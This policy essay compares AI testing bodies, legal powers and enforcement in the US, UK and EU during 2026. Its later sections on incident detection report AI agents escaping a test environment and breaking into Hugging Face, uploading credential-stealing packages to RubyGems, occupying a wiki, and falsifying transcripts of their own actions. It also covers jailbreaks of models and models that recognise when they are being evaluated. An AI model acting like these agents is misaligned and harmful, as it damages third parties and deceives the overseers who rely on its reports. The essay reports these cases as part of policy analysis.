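UK AISI began in 2023, like its American counterpart, CAISI, and also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, but it has had much more money. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The American figure included $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The Associated Press gave the American budget as $10 million and the ratio as one to eight, apparently because it left out the loan. Both versions imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

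| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | 20–30 (2026) | About $15m (2026) | Voluntary agreements with five companies (spring 2026) | Advisory; officials asked to report informally to the White House (November 2026) |
| UK AISI | More than three times CAISI's (mid-2026) | Almost six times CAISI's (mid-2026) | Voluntary | Advisory; close ties to the prime minister's office and security agencies |
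| EU AI Office's evaluation unit | 36 (July 2026) | Part of the European Commission's budget | Legal power to request access since 2 August 2026 | Findings can support fines of up to 3% of global turnover |

UK AISI's tests have found weaknesses in AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described ways around the safeguards of every system tested. The report also recorded progress, as the time needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

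Companies have acted on at least some of what the testers told them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that it had responded with engineering fixes, enforcement changes and retrained filters. CAISI also found two serious flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which the company said it fixed within one business day. More recently, according to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That comparison may understate the American work, some of which is secret.

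UK AISI is close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer treats these ties as a source of influence, while critics in Washington see CAISI's ties to the White House as a threat. The views differ partly because UK AISI has continued to publish and has kept a stable place in government. Its closeness to Downing Street would look much less attractive if a minister stopped its publications.

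Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people when those powers began. UK AISI has more people who can find problems, but it cannot order companies to fix them.

### Attempts to put the centre into law

In the United States, groups that agree on little else want Congress to give AI testing a firmer basis. The America First Policy Institute wants a law to protect CAISI's mission from a future Democratic administration. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, wants Congress to create and fund an independent testing authority.

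On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

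Even $20 million would only be permission to spend, because Congress provides the money through separate appropriations. For 2026, the funding statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million could go through CAISI, with no guaranteed minimum.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also drafted a broader bill that would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would also override state AI laws for three years. Most Democrats thought that provision too broad, and according to Transformer it left the bill with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

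Progress since then has been slow. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee debate on 12 November. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for the centre.

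A law would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but it would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the director or classifying the results. A guaranteed term for the director and a duty to publish would address those problems more directly.

### Capture and the people who know most

An agency that recruits from AI companies gains knowledge but invites suspicion that the industry has captured it. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of capture, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they have good reason to lobby for it. The public loses more in total, but each person loses too little to organise against it. Stigler tested this idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where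 farmers owned many trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts two failures. A captured regulator might be too lenient with dangerous models. It might also write rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. Stigler particularly stressed this use of regulation to keep out competitors.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that scholars and politicians alleged capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argued that an accuser must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the change. They also thought capture was usually a matter of degree, so a partly captured agency could still do more good than harm. In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler form, cultural capture,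 in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they share its social circles and admire its people. Kwak's concern applies well to AI testing, because testers and developers often trained together.

The evidence from Washington is suggestive but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, helped delay the June order. Sacks dropped his opposition once the maximum period for government testing fell from 90 days to 30. Someone close to the industry therefore influenced the order, but people disagree about whether the longer period would have served the public better. The reports about CAISSI also don't identify a finding that a company managed to change. Burns's removal points to a different danger, since the centre may have lost an expert because of the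 government's hostility to one company.

Research on officials who move to industry is mixed too. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases advertised their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners, by contrast, granted more patents, and weaker ones, to firms that later hired them. The difference may be that a lawsuit has an opponent and a public result, while few people check an examiner's routine decisions. Secret AI evaluations are more like patent examinations than lawsuits in this respect, which is another reason to publish what can safely be published.

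### Which remedies might work?

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. The Pentagon can already hire a limited number of experts outside the normal pay scale, and the America First Policy Institute has proposed letting other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms. But 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is all that Congress allowed CAISI for 2026, so permission to pay more would do little without a larger budget. Higher pay may have helped in Britain, where UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, well above usual civil service pay, and has built a much larger team than CAISI. Its bigger budget and political support may explain as much of that success as its salaries.

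Short-term appointments are another option. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is meant to place cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, and it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That suggests many people would accept a temporary government job, though expressing interest doesn't commit them to taking one. Temporary staff bring recent knowledge, which matters in a field that changes every few months. But they leave soon after learning the job and may spend their last months thinking about their next employer.

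The institute's proposed reserve would go further and let experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This could suit an agency that wants help installing software, but it would be a poor way to staff evaluations, because a tester could spend one week examining a competitor's unreleased model and the next week back at their own company.

Conflict-of-interest rules reduce that danger but also shrink the pool of recruits. A government can't easily drop the requirement that officials sell their shares, because a tester who owns part of a company stands to gain from a good result. A waiting period before officials return to industry may deter fewer people if the state pays them during it. Agencies can also assign former company employees to test other companies' models, and have someone with no industry background check their conclusions. Universities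 and non-profit research groups can lend staff under an existing federal programme, although many academics also have industry ties.

None of these replaces a permanent staff. The earlier evidence that extra staff sped up FDA reviews comes from an agency that had an established process and managers who could train newcomers. A testing centre of 30 people that changes its director several times in a year has little of either, so extra money might at first improve its work less than one would expect from the FDA figures.

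## What legal powers does a regulator of AI need?

Skilled officials can find a dangerous flaw in a model and still have no power to make the company fix it, as is the case at UK AISI.

### A ladder of powers

Six legal powers matter most, and they can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the power to demand information. It lets officials read a company's safety plans, test results and incident logs, and catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but they still learn only what the company chose to measure.

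Officials with the power to test a company's AI model can check its results for themselves. If they have no further powers, their findings are only advice. OpenAI fixed flaws that UK AISI and CAISI reported, but neither body could have forced it to.

A power to order changes lets the regulator compel a company to fix a model while it stays on sale. The regulator might demand a better filter, or restrict the riskiest features to vetted users. This power suits a flaw that the company knows how to fix, but it helps much less if the repair would take months and the model could do serious damage in the meantime.

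In that case the regulator needs the power to delay a model's release or order its withdrawal. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. But some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and then anyone can keep a copy. The regulator can't recall those copies, so it has to act before the release.

Under licensing, a company may not release a model until officials have accepted its case for safety, so the regulator no longer has to spot the danger in time. The United States has treated new drugs this way since 1962. However, harmless models would have to wait too, and a small agency would soon have a backlog. Large companies might welcome a licence that kept competitors out, as Stigler's theory of regulation predicts.

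A regulator needs the power to punish in order to enforce all its other powers, because a company that risks no penalty can ignore a request for documents or an order to withdraw a model. But a regulator that can only punish must wait until someone has broken a rule, and by then the harm may be done.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act includes most of these powers. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, even if the companies are based elsewhere. If a model carries "systemic risk", its maker must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

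Article 91 lets the Commission demand a company's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Refusing is itself an offence, as Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) points out, so a company cannot safely hide a breach by staying silent.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's documents don't establish whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

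Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

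Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected a one-in-three chance of paying the maximum, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than about €200 million. An early launch could be worth more than that to a frontier company. The threat of having to withdraw the model from the market may therefore matter more than the fine, because withdrawal would take away the gain from the breach.

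The Act does not require a licence, so a company can launch a model without the Commission's approval. Officials will often test a model only after they have asked for documents, found them insufficient and consulted the member states' representatives. This procedure protects companies from hasty decisions. The Commission has held these powers only since August, and it is not yet clear whether officials can use them quickly enough against a model that is dangerous as soon as it launches.

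### Voluntary review in the United States

American federal law has no equivalent of these articles. The White House briefly considered something similar in spring 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then spoke of a process for releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe".

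President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, was much weaker. Under the classified testing it set up, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that aides drafted the final wording on the morning of the signing.

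### The June 2026 export controls

Ten days later the administration imposed a licence on one company by other means. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, available only to selected customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

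Another company, reportedly Amazon, then warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Its government contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

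Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason but, according to Anthropic, did not describe the specific security problem.

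The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

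Nobody in the government was clearly responsible for settling the dispute. Lutnick had signed the letter and led the negotiations. Bessent had also become closely involved, and Axios reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought he was too involved. Chris Fall of CAISI held technical meetings, but no law required the government to obtain his centre's findings before it acted.

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), described "significant progress". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with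 the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### Was this a good way to act?

The main argument for the order is its speed. If Sacks was right, the public had access to a working cyber weapon that its maker would not withdraw. Congress could not have passed a law in time, but the letter took the model offline within hours and could be reversed just as easily. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis at least plausible. Mayer Brown also thought that public information about the models gave the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

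But an export control was a poor fit for the danger Sacks described, because it applies only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost access. Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government did not set a standard either. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) complained that weeks later the government had not officially explained why it had imposed the controls or lifted them. Bailey also wrote that weaker models, public since October 2025, had the same vulnerability. Without an explanation, other companies could not tell which test result might cause them to lose a product.

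Secrecy also made it harder to rule out that the administration was acting on a grudge. It had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it was not worried only about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

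The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, such as shipments of chips that inspectors can track. That is a good objection to controls on published weights, which people can copy freely, but it is less convincing here because both models ran on servers Anthropic could control.

Anthropic objected to this use of power, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bailey asks for much the same, with rules on who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and what right of appeal. A statute could set these rules and still allow an emergency order, for example by letting officials suspend a model for a week while a technical body checked the evidence.

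### Old laws and sceptical courts

The Supreme Court has made it risky for an agency to govern AI with statutes written for something else. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal across the country. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it.

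In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of generally accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still take the agency's expertise into account.

The June order could have conflicted with both decisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

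The department's best reply may be that access can eventually give away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this would probably not be enough, because export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

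The government might still have won. Judges often defer to the executive on national security. Congress had also exempted most export control decisions from the usual form of judicial review and expressly authorised interim controls on emerging technologies. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada who used Fable, did sue, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that it dropped the case once access returned. Whether the government would win therefore remains an open question, and the next company to receive such a letter could challenge it in court.

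The FDA has less of this problem, because Congress explicitly gave it the power to keep unapproved drugs off the market. An AI regulator would need a statute that is equally explicit about its powers. The statute need not fix the technical details, since *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to expressly delegate decisions to an agency. It could, for instance, let the regulator update the threshold at which a model needs review.

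### A private framework, an accord and stalled bills

The administration chose to build on voluntary review instead. On 4 August it met AI companies to go through the framework that Trump's June order called for. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the arrangement. The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats competitors alike.

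On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning. Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Breaking a signed public promise may embarrass a company, but the one-page pact is too vague to show exactly when a company has broken it.

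Congress had by then passed no law that went beyond voluntary review. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. But on 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs.

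### State laws and the fight over preemption

The main binding American duties aimed at frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

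New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but CSIS notes that it does not protect whistleblowers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both bills before they became law, though Illinois has since required audits.

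Neither law lets officials test a model or stop its release. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while those that resemble what companies already do have passed.

The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws (preemption), but a president cannot repeal a state law on his own. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December Trump issued an order to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Six months later the states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

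Companies reasonably object to fifty sets of rules, because they usually build one model for the whole country. The effect of overriding state laws on safety depends on what replaces them. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said this did too little. The Senate draft also overrides state laws but adds the power to block a model, which no state has. Overriding state laws without replacing them would leave mostly voluntary promises.

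| Power | EU | US federal government | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Article 91 | Voluntary | Published frameworks; incident reports |
| Test a model | Article 92 | Voluntary, up to 30 days | None |
| Order changes | Article 93 | None specific to AI | None |
| Delay or withdraw | Article 93 | Export controls, untested in court | None |
| License | None | Export licence, imposed on two models in June 2026 | None |
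| Punish | Article 101: 3% of turnover or €15m | Penalties for breaking export controls | Fines for breaking reporting and safety-framework duties |

### Countries without a frontier company

Most governments have to deal with models that foreign companies build. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the laws, guidelines and strategies of twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. The sample included Kenya, Peru, Japan and Britain, and counted the EU separately from France and Germany. Five researchers searched official sources for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They split each document into individual provisions and recorded who owed what to whom. They also recorded when a full search had found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results.

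Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. On evaluation, only six of 136 provisions were binding. Two of those six applied to the companies that build models, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required companies and other bodies to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. The other ten had reached the second rung of the ladder, usually only with the companies' consent.

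The figures describe legal texts rather than practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the count may understate the force of non-binding rules there. The comparison also favors the EU, because the researchers based their categories partly on EU law.

According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Anton Leicht thinks such states should stop trying to control how frontier companies develop models and instead govern how people and businesses deploy them. He argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, that enforcement against American companies is politically fragile, and that the US government will not let foreign rules constrain its AI industry. Most countries in the study already lean towards governing deployment. Their prohibitions concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is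 able to do.

The drawback of rules on use is that they often apply only after someone has caused harm. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training data and safety training, and a country that regulates only deployment does not control either.

European rules could protect people in countries without similar powers if those rules change the model that companies sell everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that the rules will not change it, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. Another argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The EU can also threaten to close a market that frontier companies want. Peru cannot credibly do that, so following Leicht's advice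 is probably the better use of its few specialists.

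## Can a regulator enforce its rules against the largest AI companies?

A legal power changes what a company does only if the company expects officials to use it. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In this model, breaking a rule is profitable whenever G > p × F, where G is the gain, F is the penalty and p is the chance of having to pay it.

### What a fine costs a frontier company

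Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue. If the company had a one-in-three chance of paying it, the fine would deter only breaches that gained the company less than about $330,000. Skipping a safety test that cost $1.8 million, or 1% of one day's revenue, would save the company more than the fine.

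Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But a company competing for customers may value an early launch at far more than the immediate profit it brings.

The EU's ceiling on fines is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. Three percent is about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales, but for a fast-growing company the ceiling depends heavily on which year is used. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would give a ceiling of $168 million, less than its average daily revenue a year later. If the Commission fined it in 2027 based on its 2026 turnover, the ceiling would be about $1.5 billion, assuming that fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's.

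Becker's model seems to imply that huge fines are better than hiring more inspectors, because fines cost the state little. In practice, legislatures cap fines, courts cut those they find disproportionate, and officials may hesitate to impose a penalty that could ruin a company. A larger fine can therefore make punishment less likely.

The formula also omits damage to a company's reputation, which can matter more than the fine, depending on who is harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances, and found that their reputational losses were about 7.5 times their legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' losses in market value were about the size of their legal penalties, so reputation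 added almost nothing. Investors and customers seem to punish a company much more for cheating them than for harming strangers. An AI company that leaks its customers' data should therefore expect a larger reputational loss than one whose model attacks a third party.

Loss of market access takes away the gain itself, as happened to Anthropic for over two weeks in June under American export controls. Personal liability can deter a manager who would risk the shareholders' money but not prison. The EU's fines for general-purpose models fall on companies, so they don't have this effect.

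### Escalating sanctions

Regulators rarely begin with their harshest penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained why this can be sensible. They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. Officials start at the bottom, move up only while the company refuses to comply, and move back down when it cooperates.

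They reasoned that companies have mixed motives. Some will obey once they understand a rule, and punishing them immediately teaches them to hide problems and hire lawyers. Others will exploit a regulator that only talks. A regulator that starts gently and escalates predictably can deal with both, provided that companies believe it will impose its most severe penalties if it has to.

The EU can take most of these steps for general-purpose models, from requesting documents to fining a company or having its model withdrawn from the market. The Trump administration had few of these options in June, when it went from talks with Anthropic to a licence requirement.

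Companies may doubt that the EU would impose the penalties at the top of its enforcement pyramid. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. A company that expects the Commission to back down in a trade dispute has less reason to answer its letters fully. Gradual escalation is also too slow for a model that could do irreversible damage within days, so officials would need to start with an order near the top of the pyramid and relax it later.

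### Who notices the breach?

None of these sanctions works until someone detects a violation. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, it was Hugging Face that found the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had called in law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that sources told Reuters OpenAI had been unaware of the attack until it saw Hugging Face's post.

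Accounts differ on how EU officials learned of the incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before the companies' incidents became public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials had an interest in appearing well informed, but they were in a better position than Benifei to know. Even by their account, the AI Office relied on OpenAI to tell it about an escape that OpenAI itself had reportedly missed.

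Incident reports require few state resources and come from the people who hold the logs, but the company decides what counts as an incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems before they added rules for models, and a hack that causes no physical damage may fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts.

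OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials, according to Herbosch. Independent researchers exposed the incident in September, and a Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

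In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission said on 7 September that it had received a report on this but would not say when the report arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission's statement is the better evidence, but without a date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly or only after researchers had found the posts.

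Companies might report more incidents if doing so carried less legal risk. The EU's code of practice already treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests going further with a safe harbour like the one in aviation, where those who report are protected from sanctions. This would bring in more information but let some careless companies go unpunished. LawAI, a research institute that also hosts Herbosch's article, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident under California's SB 53 require physical harm or enormous damage. The institute wants developers to report every time a model escapes their controls, even when this causes no such harm, and to preserve the evidence for five years.

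Complaints come from people the company doesn't control. In August, the EU opened a complaint tool and a separate channel for businesses that build on others' models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But victims and customers usually see only the effects. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but could not say who ran the agent.

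Whistleblowers can supply evidence that victims lack, especially about what managers knew. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where the law let them claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% in industries where it did not. The industries differ in other ways too, but the gap is large. The EU's new whistleblower tool for AI offers a secure channel but no reward, and an engineer with valuable shares in the company would give up a great deal by using it.

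Inspection is the one method that does not depend on someone reporting a problem. Officials can look for problems that the company has missed or hidden, and check its reports against its logs. But a unit of 36 people cannot watch every internal test, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. In practice, inspectors rely on the other channels to decide where to look.

### A product built to pass the test

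Even a well-equipped inspector can get a false result if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise a laboratory test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. When it recognised a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

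Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments aboard. California's regulator investigated, and Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that did not solve the problem. The company confessed in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. A few weeks earlier, an employee had told Californian officials about the cheating, against his managers' instructions. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, in addition to much larger sums for repairs and compensation, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison.

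An AI company could train a model to behave well when it recognises an official evaluation. A model can also learn this without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best did so far better than chance, though not as well as people. Herbosch notes that some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified transcripts of their own actions.

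The closest equivalent of West Virginia's road test of Volkswagen cars would be to compare a model's behaviour in official tests with logs of how customers use it. This would intrude on customers' privacy, which measuring exhaust does not. Guilt would also be harder to prove, because a neural network contains no readable instruction like the program Volkswagen's engineers wrote to do one thing in the laboratory and another on the road.

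### The EU's first information requests

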